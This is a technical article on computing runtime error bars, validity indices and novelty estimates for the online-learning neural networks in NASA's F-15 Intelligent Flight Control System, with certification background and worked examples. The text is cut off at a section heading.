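# Runtime confidence and novelty estimates for online-learning flight control networks

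## The learning networks on NASA's F-15 and the evidence certification asks for

The Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) was a NASA research project that put neural networks into the flight controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter and flew them in stages from 1999 until the late 2000s. A neural network computes its output from its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and it learns by changing them. Most networks stop learning before they are used, but some of those on the F-15 were online-learning networks, which continue to learn during use. Their weights, and in one design the number of their nodes, kept changing while the aircraft flew.

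If a network keeps changing during a flight, nobody can test in advance the exact version that will be running twenty minutes in. Two groups, one at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and one at West Virginia University, therefore wrote software that computed in flight how far the network's output or input could be trusted, a number called a runtime estimate. Aviation authorities normally rely instead on design-time evidence, meaning the reviews, analyses and tests that a developer completes before the software enters service.

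NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center ran the flights, and Ames designed the networks. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, an account by Bomben, Smolka and other project pilots and engineers, the Institute for Scientific Research in Fairmont, West Virginia, turned that design into software, and Boeing programmed the aircraft's flight control computers. The project's secondary goal, already stated in NASA's 2002 fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System*, was to develop a way to verify and validate neural networks for flight-critical use.

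### Why let a network learn in flight

The F-15 has two stabilators, horizontal tail surfaces that each pivot as a whole. Moving them together pitches the nose up or down, and moving them in opposite directions helps to roll the aircraft. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that if one jams, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching moment and also causes considerable roll. The jam also changes the surface positions needed to hold the aircraft in trim. Bomben and colleagues list these positions before and after the left stabilator froze four degrees from its trim position. The right stabilator went from 3.4 to 6.4 degrees to carry the pitch trim alone, and the ailerons, which had been within half a degree of neutral, went to 5.9 and −5.2 degrees to cancel the roll.

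Engineers already used gain scheduling to adapt a controller to changing conditions. On the ground, they work out a separate set of gains (the multipliers that turn an error into a surface movement) for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer looks up the right set. Each set is a conventional controller, so they can test it by conventional means. But they must be able to list the conditions, and Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that they cannot do this for damage, because the possible degrees of surface failure and structural loss form an infinite set. A network that learns the aircraft's new behaviour needs no such list, but it brings a new hazard. Jacklin warns that a controller with enough freedom to rescue a damaged aircraft can also make a healthy one unflyable if its software malfunctions.

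The project never broke anything in order to test this. NASA's summary of the second controller explains that software simulated the failures, for instance by inserting a command that held a surface at a chosen position. Engineers on the project sorted the failures by the standard equation of motion,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where x is the state of the aircraft (its angles and rates), u the positions of its control surfaces, A the way the state evolves by itself and B the effect of the controls. A frozen stabilator changes B and so counts as a B-matrix failure. For an A-matrix failure the team altered the gain that moved the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which made the aircraft less stable.

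### The two controllers

The first controller tried to identify what had changed. It worked with stability and control derivatives, which give the change in an aerodynamic force or moment for a small change in the aircraft's state or in the position of a control surface. One example is the change in pitching moment per degree of angle of attack. These derivatives give the controller a model of the aircraft, from which it can calculate suitable gains.

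*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the sequence. A pre-trained network, fixed before take-off, supplied 26 derivatives for the current flight condition from wind-tunnel data. A parameter-identification algorithm compared the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's response over the last ten seconds and re-estimated 13 of the derivatives. The differences between these estimates and the wind-tunnel values went to the online-learning network, a dynamic cell structure (DCS), a self-organizing network that can add nodes as it learns. The DCS stored each difference with the flight condition in which it arose. When the aircraft returned to a similar condition, the DCS recalled the difference as a correction, and the controller's model used the sum of the wind-tunnel value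 and the correction.

The storage mattered because parameter identification works only while the aircraft is manoeuvring. In smooth flight the estimates became erratic, so the algorithm ran four validity tests on them and the DCS learned only from those that passed. These tests check the data going into the network, whereas the validity index discussed below assesses its output. On one set of recorded flight data, the DCS grew to 22 nodes joined by 70 edges, a structure determined by the flight data rather than chosen by a designer.

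The DCS had a real error to correct, because the developers had trained the fixed network on data for square engine nozzles and the aircraft had round ones. Williams recounts in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team noticed only after the 1999 flights and then left the mistake in place as a built-in experiment. The complete system flew open loop in the summer of 2003, meaning that the aircraft recorded the learned corrections and sent them to the ground but did not pass them to the controller. Those flights could show whether the network learned something sensible, but not what would happen once its output moved the control surfaces.

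The second controller made no attempt to identify the failure. Its core was dynamic inversion, a method that starts from the angular acceleration the pilot's command calls for and solves a simplified model of the aircraft backwards for the surface deflections that would produce it. A reference model defined the response the pilot ought to feel, and ordinary feedback on the difference between that response and the real one made up for inaccuracies in the inversion. The online-learning network added a further correction for errors too large for the feedback to handle. Burken and colleagues give its output as

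U_ad = WᵀB_a,

where B_a is a list of functions of the network's inputs (sensor readings, commands and a constant) and W the list of weights. While the aircraft flew, the weights followed the rule

dW/dt = −G(Z·B_a + L·|Z|·W).

Z is the learning signal, which the controller computes from the tracking error. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit. This type of network is called sigma-pi because its output is a weighted sum (sigma) of products (pi) of input functions. The team left out the product terms in flight to keep the number of weights down, so each network was a weighted sum of its inputs. The diagram in Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* shows seven weights for the pitch-axis network. A dead zone stopped the learning whenever the error was small. The team set it at 120 percent of the signal that a healthy aircraft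 produced in the simulator, so that the network would not adapt when nothing was wrong.

Flights with this controller began in early 2006, and this time the network's output did reach the control surfaces.

Hageman and colleagues call the first scheme indirect adaptation, because learning changes the controller's model of the aircraft, and call schemes that turn the feedback signals straight into extra commands direct. The 2002 fact sheet reverses these labels in places. The difference affects how an engineer can judge what a network has learned. In the first scheme, a learned correction to a derivative has a physical meaning, so the engineer can compare it with wind-tunnel data. The second controller's weights have no physical counterpart. They are whatever values have reduced the error so far, and Jacklin notes that a correct set of weights need not be unique or even exist.

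In both designs, the learning software ran on a research computer separate from the four-channel flight control computers. The flight control computers held conventional control laws that took over when a safety monitor or the pilot switched the research system off.

### What DO-178B required before flight

NASA could fly these networks because the F-15 was a research aircraft under NASA's own safety review. A civil aircraft in the United States needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which in those years judged flight software by DO-178B, a document issued in 1992 by RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organizations. An FAA circular let developers show compliance by other means. Jacklin writes that because nobody had defined those means, the industry generally treated DO-178B as a set of requirements.

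Under DO-178B, a developer states what the software must do in testable terms, such as an accuracy or a time limit. The developer then plans the test cases, justifies each one, explains how together they cover the requirements, and sets the pass and fail criteria before running any tests, preferably before writing any code. The software must also behave in service as it did under test. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues connect this last condition with the common view that learning systems will be very hard to certify.

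A learning controller can go through the formal steps of this process, and the IFCS team completed much of it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a test plan made up of "shall statements", each with a scripted procedure and a pass or fail verdict from both the test conductor and a witness. The difficulty is that the network begins to change after it has passed.

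Jacklin and colleagues illustrate it with the smallest possible case, a system that has a single parameter x to learn. The learning rule moves x downhill on a curve of error, and the curve has two valleys, one deeper than the other. Which valley x ends up in depends on where it starts. Some invented numbers show how little it can take. Let the error be

E(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 0.31.

If learning starts at x = 0.05 and takes small steps downhill, x settles near −1.04, where the error is about 0.005. If it starts at x = 0.10, the slope runs the other way and x settles near 0.96, where the error is about 0.60. If every ground test began at 0.05, every test would pass and the record would show a controller with almost no error. The same code started at 0.10 would settle at an error more than a hundred times as large and stay there. Starting from the same point every time would fix this, but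 Jacklin and colleagues rule it out in practice because a controller may have to restart in the air after a reboot, or begin learning whenever the pilot switches it on. Real networks also have dozens of parameters and many valleys where learning can settle.

Nothing in the example is random. V. Santhanam observed in a 2005 conference talk, cited by Jacklin and colleagues, that adaptive software behaves deterministically if it gets the same inputs from the same starting conditions. Some developers concluded that ordinary methods would be enough, but Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argued in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proof cannot certify these systems because such methods rest on assumptions that online learning systems violate.

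Santhanam's observation is correct, but determinism only guarantees that a tester can repeat a run, without reducing the number of runs that matter. A full grid of three parameters at five values each takes 5³ = 125 simulations, and a grid of ten such parameters takes nearly ten million. For a learning controller, the grid also has to cover the history of the flight, because the weights depend on everything that came before, including what the pilot did. He, Lee and Davies add that pilot and controller may adapt to each other in harmful ways, and a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation did appear in the 2006 flights with a frozen stabilator.

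Jacklin's own position lies between the two camps and is the most useful of the three to someone preparing a case. He lists 25 items that DO-178B calls for and marks six as harder for adaptive software, including the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. He accepts that a developer can write documents for all six, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether their contents are adequate. The FAA and the engineer who represents it on the project have to judge this, and in 2008 they had no precedent because the FAA had not certified any flight controller that learned.

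He sees two ways to close the gap. One is to narrow the controller's task until a test plan can cover it, which gives up some of the reason for wanting a learning network. The other is to deploy the controller with tools that assess it continuously while it runs.

Those tools supply evidence about one output or one input at one moment, whereas design-time evidence supports a general claim about every flight the aircraft may make. A reviewer can study design-time evidence for months and send it back. A runtime estimate can take account of the network's current weights, which no ground test could have done, but nobody reviews it before it has to be used or disregarded in flight. The program that computes the estimate is also flight software, with its own requirements and tests.

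### Three estimates and the people who built them

NASA Ames developed the Confidence Tool under NASA's Aviation Safety Program to estimate how uncertain the network's current output is. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes how the software calculates an error bar while the network operates. The error bar is a band around the output meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. The method is Bayesian, which means it treats the output as a probability distribution and estimates the spread. Jacklin and colleagues note that the tool cannot tell a local solution from the best one. In the example of the two valleys above, it might well give a narrow error bar to a learning process that had settled at x = 0.96.

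The other two estimates come from West Virginia University, where NASA funded the work through its Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Facility. The validity index measures how well local data support an output of the DCS network in the first controller. A DCS spreads its nodes over the conditions it has met, so it has many observations for some regions of flight and hardly any for others. In a doctoral dissertation at the university, Liu defines the index as a measure of the trustworthiness of each output, computed from statistics that the network gathers as it adapts, and reports that it identifies regions where data are sparse or learning is inadequate.

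The third question is whether the input is unfamiliar. A novelty detector tests whether the data entering the network, rather than the network's output, lie outside the region covered by known normal data. The West Virginia group used support vector data description (SVDD), which encloses the normal data in the smallest possible sphere and treats any point outside it as novel. Liu, Cukic and Gururajan (2007) later published the group's approach as a case study in *Validating neural network-based online adaptive systems*.

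The three can disagree without any of them being wrong. An input may be ordinary and yet fall in a part of the flight envelope where the DCS has learned little, in which case the detector raises no alarm but the validity index is low. Conversely, if a stabilator jams, the data move outside the sphere at once and the detector raises an alarm, but the designers installed the learning network to handle such failures. Novelty alone therefore cannot be a reason to switch the network off. The West Virginia researchers partly allowed for this in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, where they use the degree and duration of novelty to distinguish a passing transient from a failure.

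## Computing a Bayesian error bar while the network learns

After a few seconds of flight data, many different sets of weights would fit the data about equally well, and each set would give a somewhat different output for the present input. The more these outputs differ, the wider the error bar has to be. The Confidence Tool measures this spread. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues explain that it computes the probability distribution of the network's output from the posterior distribution of the weights, which gives the probability of each set of weights given the data. They give no formula, but they cite Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, which contains the standard derivation.

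### From a prior to an error bar

Let f(x, w) be the output of a network with inputs x and weights w. The method assumes that, for the right weights, each measured target y equals f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². It also assumes a prior, which is a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. In the simplest version, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ².

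By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data given those weights. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of that product is

M(w) = Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))²/(2σ²) + |w|²/(2τ²).

The sum measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the last term penalizes large weights. The most probable weights, ŵ, minimize M. The flatter M is around ŵ, the less certain ŵ is, because more of the nearby weights are almost as probable. The Hessian A, the matrix of second derivatives of M at ŵ, measures how sharply M curves there. When M is exactly quadratic, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance A⁻¹.

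It remains to carry the uncertainty from the weights to the output. A small change δ in the weights changes the output by gᵀδ, where g lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The variance of gᵀδ is gᵀA⁻¹g. Adding the noise in the measurement itself gives

s² = σ² + gᵀA⁻¹g,

and the 95 percent error bar is the output plus or minus 1.96s. Because g depends on the present input, the same network at the same moment can have a narrow bar in one flight condition and a wide one in another.

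### Why the formula is exact for a sigma-pi network

The full sigma-pi design sorts its input functions into groups and multiplies every member of one group by every member of the others, an operation called a Kronecker product. Larson and colleagues list three kinds of input. Sensor feedback lets the network correct for A-matrix failures, control commands for B-matrix failures, and constant terms for an aircraft that is out of trim.

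*Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation*, by Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, describes one version with three groups of inputs. The first group contains a constant, the airspeed, its square and the altitude. The second contains angular rates and an S-shaped function of the commanded acceleration, and the third contains a constant, the angle of attack and the sideslip angle. If the second group has five members, multiplying one member from each group gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 products, each with its own weight. The pitch network that was flown did not use these products and needed only seven weights.

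With or without the products, the output is WᵀB_a, and B_a depends only on the inputs. The output may curve sharply with airspeed, but it is a straight-line function of each weight. The gradient g is therefore just B_a, and the Hessian is

A = ΣB_aB_aᵀ/σ² + I/τ²,

where the sum runs over the samples so far and I is the identity matrix. M is exactly quadratic, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the formula for s² involves no approximation, provided that the assumptions about the noise and the prior are true.

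A multilayer network has no such property. Perhinschi and colleagues also tested a network with a single hidden layer, whose output has the form

y = Σⱼ wⱼ S(Σₖ vⱼₖxₖ + θⱼ) + θ₀,

where S is an S-shaped function such as S(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The weights v sit inside S, so M is no longer quadratic. The usual remedy is to pretend that it is, by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior around ŵ and replacing the network by its tangent there. Rivals and Personnaz construct confidence intervals for neural models from this kind of linear expansion and stress the assumptions behind it. They also use the expansion to detect ill-conditioned networks, in which the data leave some combinations of weights almost undetermined.

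The approximation can be badly wrong where S flattens out. Suppose a network consists of S(vx) alone, the posterior for v has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and x = 1. At the mean, the output is 0.98 and the slope of S is only 0.018, so the tangent gives a 95 percent band (leaving noise aside) from 0.91 to 1.05. The upper end is impossible, because S never exceeds 1. The lower end is even further off, and too high, because v could plausibly be as low as 0.08, which would give an output of 0.52.

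This matters because Gupta and Schumann built the tool to handle both kinds of network. A designer also cannot simply choose the sigma-pi network to get an exact error bar, because it performed worst of the three networks that Perhinschi and colleagues compared in roll and pitch. With the right stabilator jammed at −4 degrees and no pilot input, the roll-rate error had a standard deviation of 1.69 degrees per second with the sigma-pi network, 0.92 with the single-hidden-layer network and 1.30 with no network. With the stabilator jammed at +8 degrees, the aircraft was unstable both with the sigma-pi network and with no network, but the other two networks kept it under control.

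### Updating the estimate during flight

Inverting A from scratch at every time step would waste effort, since each new sample adds only one term to it. Let P stand for A⁻¹ and b for the current value of B_a. When a sample arrives, the program computes

k = Pb/(σ² + bᵀPb),

ŵ ← ŵ + k(y − ŵᵀb),

P ← P − k bᵀP.

This is recursive least squares, a special case of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track changing quantities from noisy measurements. The program can discard each sample after using it, because P and ŵ summarize all the samples so far.

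The computation per sample grows with the square of the number of weights. Seven weights need about 130 multiplications and divisions per sample, and sixty need about 7,400. The research computer on the F-15 had three boards with 400-megahertz processors, according to Larson and colleagues, so either network size would have been a trivial load. Rounding errors are a more serious concern because over a long flight they can make P yield a negative variance. Engineers commonly guard against this by storing a square root of P instead of P.

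A multilayer network needs more computation because its Hessian depends on the weights and changes whenever they change. Recalculating it exactly means reprocessing the stored data. Ten minutes at 20 samples a second is 12,000 samples, and with 60 weights each recalculation would take tens of millions of multiplications. In practice a designer would keep only recent data or not update the older terms, which adds another approximation.

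The engineer must choose two numbers in the formula, the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ². The prior variance soon stops mattering where data are plentiful, but it remains decisive where there are none. If a weight's basis function has been zero throughout the flight, the variance of that weight is still exactly τ². The noise variance matters everywhere, because the bar can never be narrower than ±1.96σ. Setting σ² to a quarter of its real value makes the bar about half as wide as it should be, so it contains the measured value about two thirds of the time instead of 95 percent.

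Jacklin and colleagues consider it a strength that the Confidence Tool needs only two tuning parameters, which engineers can easily compute from preliminary information about the process and measurement noise. These parameters may be τ² and σ². But "process noise" is also the Kalman filter's term for random change in the quantity being tracked. Under that reading, the filter assumes that the true weights drift and adds a constant to the diagonal of P before each new sample. The two readings lead to different behaviour after a failure.

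### A network with one weight, before and after damage

A network with a single weight w and a single input x has output wx. If the prior variance of w is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04, the error bar at x = 1 before any data arrive is ±1.96√1.04, or ±2.00.

Now let ten samples arrive, all at input 1. The Hessian is 10/0.04 + 1 = 251, so the variance of the weight is 1/251, or about 0.004. At input 1 the error bar is

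±1.96√(0.04 + 0.004) = ±0.41,

and nearly all of it comes from the noise. At input 5 the uncertainty in the weight counts 25 times as much, and the bar is

±1.96√(0.04 + 25 × 0.004) = ±0.73.

These error bars are for the next measurement, which includes noise. For the underlying value, the engineer would drop the 0.04 and get ±0.12 and ±0.62. A specification has to state which kind of error bar it uses.

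Suppose damage changes the true weight from 0.2 to 1.0. The table shows the network as more samples arrive at input 1. To keep the arithmetic clear, each measurement equals its expected value.

| Samples since the damage | Learned weight | Error at input 1 | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | ±0.411 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | ±0.409 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | ±0.405 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | ±0.402 |
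| 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 | ±0.398 |

When the damage occurs, the error is twice the width of the bar, but the bar keeps shrinking. It would have shrunk by the same amounts if the aircraft had not been damaged, because the formula for A contains the inputs and the two variances but no measured values of y. The residuals, which are the differences between measured and predicted values, change ŵ but do not affect P.

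The longer the healthy flight before the damage, the longer the error stays outside the bar, because the old data outweigh the new more heavily. With 1,000 samples before the damage instead of ten, the error stays outside the bar for about 1,040 further samples, or 52 seconds at 20 samples a second.

One way to make the bar respond is to re-estimate the noise variance from recent residuals. If the network had not yet begun to adapt, ten residuals of about 0.8 on top of the ordinary noise would raise the estimated variance from 0.04 to 0.68 and the bar to about ±1.6. In *Probabilistic indirect adaptive control for systems with input dependent noise*, Herzallah describes adaptive filters that estimate the noise statistics along with the system's behaviour as the classical approach to uncertain parameters. Re-estimating the variance still treats a steady error in one direction as random scatter,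 and it needs several samples to react.

The program can instead forget old data by multiplying the accumulated data term in A by 0.9 before adding each sample, which limits its memory to roughly the last ten samples. With steady inputs, the error bar settles at ±0.41. The damage does not widen it, but the network learns faster, and the error falls inside the bar after seven samples. The bar widens when informative data stop arriving. After 50 samples with the input near zero, it would be about ±1.35 at input 1, although nothing is wrong with the network or the aircraft. Adding process noise to P has a similar effect.

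The bar also widens when the inputs move. If the pilot's manoeuvre takes the input from 1 to 5 just after the damage, the bar widens from ±0.41 to ±0.73, but the error grows from 0.8 to 4.0. The bar widens because the network has had little data near input 5, and it would widen by the same amount in a healthy aircraft.

### Which of these the NASA tool used

Gupta and Schumann state that the tool computed its error bars from the history of the training data and the network's parameters. They do not say whether it re-estimated the noise or discarded old data, and neither do Gupta and colleagues or Jacklin and colleagues. The mention of process noise is the best, though weak, evidence that the tool did some forgetting.

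Jacklin (2006) writes in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the tool examines the variance of the network's parameters "without knowing correct value of network weights", but his diagram shows the weights as an input to the tool. For a sigma-pi network, the formula for s² does not use the values of the weights. The tool may have used them to re-estimate the prior or to measure how much they were fluctuating, or it may have taken them in only because the same software also served multilayer networks.

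The published simulations cannot settle the question either. The error bar widens at a failure, but the pilot moves the stick at about the same time, so the inputs and the residuals change together. The bar also widened for a while in a run with a healthy aircraft. A reviewer could separate the explanations by holding the inputs steady, changing the aircraft's response in the simulator and checking whether the bar's width changes.

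The formula also requires a measured target, y, to compare with the network's output, but no sensor on the F-15 measures the correction the network should have produced. The controller has only the tracking error, so any Bayesian estimate for this network must use that as a stand-in for y. The quality of the error bar depends on how good a stand-in it is.

A related difficulty is that the flight network did not learn by Bayes' rule. Its weights followed the law given earlier, so they need not equal ŵ. If the weights in use are w, the mean squared error of the output is

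σ² + bᵀA⁻¹b + (bᵀ(w − ŵ))².

The standard formula leaves out the last term. In the one-weight example after ten samples, with ŵ at 0.20, a network that used a weight of 0.50 would have a typical error of 0.37, but the formula would give 0.21. A developer can compute the missing term, but only by running the recursion alongside the flight network to get ŵ.

*Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (2006) extends the method from the output to the individual weights. It defines one measure of how sensitive the output is to each weight and another of how much confidence each weight deserves. For a network linear in its weights, the sensitivity is the basis function that the weight multiplies, and the diagonal of P gives the variance of each weight. An engineer can then see whether a wide error bar comes from one poorly determined weight or from many.

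### Gaussian errors, independent samples and a single solution

Gupta and Schumann calculate the 95 percent error bar from the standard deviation by assuming that errors are normally distributed. If the mean and variance are correct but the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 74 percent of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Guaranteeing 95 percent requires 4.47 standard deviations, which widens the bar from ±0.41 to ±0.94.

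The Gaussian assumption matters most for very rare errors. Jacklin and colleagues suggest that the tool could, with modification, guarantee a maximum network error for certification, but a Gaussian distribution has no maximum. A developer could widen the error bar to 6.1 standard deviations, where the formula gives a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding it, but data from one flight cannot show whether the errors are still Gaussian that far out.

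The method also assumes that errors in successive samples are independent, but in a feedback loop they are correlated. In the version that Perhinschi and colleagues describe, the network's inputs include its own previous outputs, and its learning signal includes the accumulated sum of past errors, so an error at one moment persists into the next. If the correlation between one error and the next is 0.9, then 200 samples contain about as much information as 200 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 10.5 independent samples. In the one-weight example, the formula would give an error bar of ±0.14 for the underlying value at input 5, when the correct bar would be ±0.60.

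Feedback can also make the learned weights wrong on average, and more data then narrow the error bar around the wrong value. In the mechanism Jacklin and colleagues describe, once a controller works well, its commands hardly change, and most of the remaining variation in the sensor readings is noise. The learning algorithm then relates tiny changes in control to that noise, and its parameters tend towards zero if it is left running.

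The effect is easy to calculate for one weight. If the real variation in the input has variance v and the sensor adds noise of variance n, least squares settles at the true weight multiplied by v/(v + n). When the two variances are equal, the network learns half the true value. When good control has reduced v to a ninth of n, it learns a tenth. Every noisy sample still adds to A, so the error bar keeps narrowing. Jacklin and colleagues mention two remedies, switching the learning off at times or adding small deliberate movements to the commands, but warn that both are very difficult to verify.

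They also admit that the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from the best one. Whether this is a weakness depends on the type of network. With a fixed set of samples, M for a sigma-pi network is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so learning cannot settle in a worse one. That minimum may still be a poor fit if the network lacks the functions it needs. For a multilayer network, M can have many minima, and the Hessian describes only the one where the weights lie.

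In the two-valley curve from the previous section, the Hessian barely distinguishes the good valley from the bad one. The second derivative, 12x² − 4, is 8.9 at the bottom of the good valley and 7.1 at the bottom of the bad one, so an error bar based on it would be only 12 percent wider in the bad valley, although the error there is more than a hundred times as large. Estimating the noise from the residuals would reveal this difference, which is a second reason to do it.

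### How often the bar contains the true value when the data change

An error bar is calibrated if it contains its target value at the stated rate, which engineers can check by counting. In the one-weight example, the bar of ±0.41 contains about 95 percent of new measurements while the aircraft is undamaged. Immediately after the damage, the measurements centre on a point 0.8 from the bar's centre, and the bar contains fewer than 3 percent of them.

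Conformal prediction sets the width of the error bar without assuming Gaussian errors. The engineer collects n errors on data the network has not learned from, sorts them by size, and uses the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of the bar. This requires at least 19 errors. The bar contains the next value with at least 95 percent probability, whatever the error distribution, as long as the next error is exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 errors are equally likely.

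Damage breaks that condition. With a long record of healthy flight, the conformal half-width in the example would be about 0.39, and after the damage the error bar would contain about 2 percent of the measurements. Dropping the Gaussian assumption gives no protection here because the damage shifts the centre of the errors.

An adaptive version adjusts the half-width h after every sample:

h ← h + η(m − 0.05),

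where m is 1 if the last value fell outside the bar and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the speed. Adding up these steps over T samples shows that the proportion of misses equals 0.05 plus the total change in h divided by ηT. If the errors stay within some limit, so does h, and over a long enough time the proportion of misses approaches 5 percent even if the aircraft changes in the middle.

How soon this helps depends on η. Suppose the network stops learning when the damage occurs, so the error stays at 0.8. With η = 0.1, five misses in a row raise the half-width from 0.39 to 0.87 in a quarter of a second, at 20 samples a second. In healthy flight, however, each chance miss would widen the bar by about 25 percent. With η = 0.001, the bar is much steadier but takes about 430 misses, or more than 20 seconds, to reach 0.8. If the damage came early in an hour-long flight, the miss rate for the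 whole hour would still be only about 6 percent.

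## Computing a validity index for a self-organizing network

Each node of the dynamic cell structure (DCS) in the first F-15 controller covers a small part of the flight envelope, so a program can count the samples in that part and add up their errors. The validity index is a score for each output, computed from these local counts and errors.

### How a DCS predicts and learns

Bruske and Sommer introduced the design in *Dynamic Cell Structures* in the mid-1990s. Every node has a position in the input space and an output value. The F-15 system used five of these networks, each for a different aerodynamic coefficient. *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) lists the inputs to the pitching-moment network as Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip. The designer has to rescale these inputs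 before measuring distances, or a thousand feet of altitude would outweigh any change in Mach number.

For an input x, the program finds the nearest node, called the best-matching unit, and blends its output with the outputs of the nodes linked to it:

y = Σaⱼoⱼ/Σaⱼ, with aⱼ = 1/(1 + κ|x − wⱼ|²).

Here wⱼ is the position of node j, oⱼ is its output, and κ is a constant that sets how quickly a node's influence fades with distance. Bruske and Sommer describe the output as a weighted sum, and dividing by the total weight makes it an average. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes the F-15 network more simply, with the nearest node's output as the network's output. The choice affects the index, as the example below shows.

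Each training sample consists of an input and a target. For every sample, the program does the following:

1. It finds the nearest and second-nearest nodes and sets the strength of the link between them to 1. It multiplies the strengths of other links by a constant slightly below 1 and deletes any link that has become too weak. This is the competitive Hebbian rule, and it joins nodes that respond to the same inputs.
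2. It moves the nearest node part of the way towards the input, and moves the linked nodes by a fraction of their own distance. This is Kohonen's rule.
3. It adjusts the outputs of the same nodes to bring y closer to the target.
4. It adds the squared error to a running total for the nearest node.

After a set number of samples, the program inserts a new node between the node with the most accumulated error and its linked neighbour with the most. It then divides the accumulated error among the three. Charles Jorgensen of NASA Ames wrote the NASA version. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2006), this version starts with two nodes, adds each new one where it will reduce the overall error most, and keeps the error evenly spread over all the nodes throughout learning.

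This kind of network learns quickly, which makes it attractive for use in flight. On a standard test, separating two interlocking spirals of points, Bruske and Sommer's network made no errors after 135 passes through the data, compared with the 20,000 passes they cite for a conventional multilayer network. They also warn that noise makes the links harder to learn, and that when data are sparse and the designer already knows the shape of the input space, a network with that knowledge built in does better.

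### From a radial basis network to the validity index

The index comes from chemical engineering. Leonard, Kramer and Ungar (1992) presented a "validity index network" in *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds*. It calculated a confidence interval for each prediction and indicated where the fit was poor or the network was extrapolating. They derived it from the radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre, so the training errors near that centre are evidence about that unit in particular. In an ordinary multilayer network, errors cannot be tied to individual units in this way, because changing one weight can alter the output almost everywhere.

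A DCS node is itself a radial basis function, so the same idea applies. *Predicting with Confidence* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2005) defines the validity index as an estimated confidence interval for each DCS output. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) calls the computation straightforward and efficient. One reason is that the growth rule already requires a total of squared errors for each node, so the index needs little more than a count of samples. The index does need its own copy of the total, because the growth rule redistributes the original whenever it inserts a node.

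The formula below applies the textbook confidence interval for a mean to each node. It fits the definition by Liu and colleagues, but it is an illustration, and the West Virginia software may differ in its details. Let nⱼ be the number of samples for which node j was nearest and eᵢ their errors. Then

sⱼ² = Σeᵢ²/(nⱼ − 1),

cⱼ = t·sⱼ/√nⱼ,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with nⱼ − 1 degrees of freedom. It is close to 2 for large samples and rises steeply for very small ones. The divisor is nⱼ − 1 because the samples have already served once to fit the node's output. The half-width of the interval at input x is the average of the cⱼ, with the same weights as the output:

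C(x) = Σaⱼcⱼ/Σaⱼ.

A wide interval means low trust, so a designer who wants a score that rises with trust has to convert it. One simple conversion is

V = d/(d + C),

where d is an error the controller can tolerate. The score is 1 for an interval of zero width and one half when C equals d.

### Two nodes with the same total error

Suppose node A has 64 samples and node B has 4, and each has a total squared error of 0.10. The growth rule treats them alike because it compares only total errors. For node A, s is 0.040, t is 2.00 and the half-width is 0.010. For node B, s is 0.183, t is 3.18 and the half-width is 0.290, 29 times as large. The larger s accounts for a factor of 4.6, the smaller sample for a factor of 4, and the larger t for a factor of 1.6. With d = 0.05, node A scores 0.83 and node B scores 0.15.

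Now place A at 0 and B at 1 on a single rescaled input, link them, and set κ to 10.

| Input | Weight of node A | Half-width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.64 | 0.111 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.267 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.189 | 0.21 |

Between the nodes, the score falls as it should when the input moves from the well-sampled region to the sparse one. Outside them, it can be too high. An input of 4 is three units beyond the last node, yet it scores higher than an input at node B. This happens because the weights become nearly equal far from both nodes, so part of A's high score counts towards a region where the network has no data. If the output came from the nearest node alone, the problem would be worse, because an input of −3 would get A's full score of 0.83.

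The remedy is to check the activations aⱼ before dividing them by their total. The larger of the two activations is 1 at an input of 0 and 0.01 at an input of −3. A designer can set a minimum activation below which the score is zero, or use a separate novelty detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Sparse data, poor fits and outdated targets

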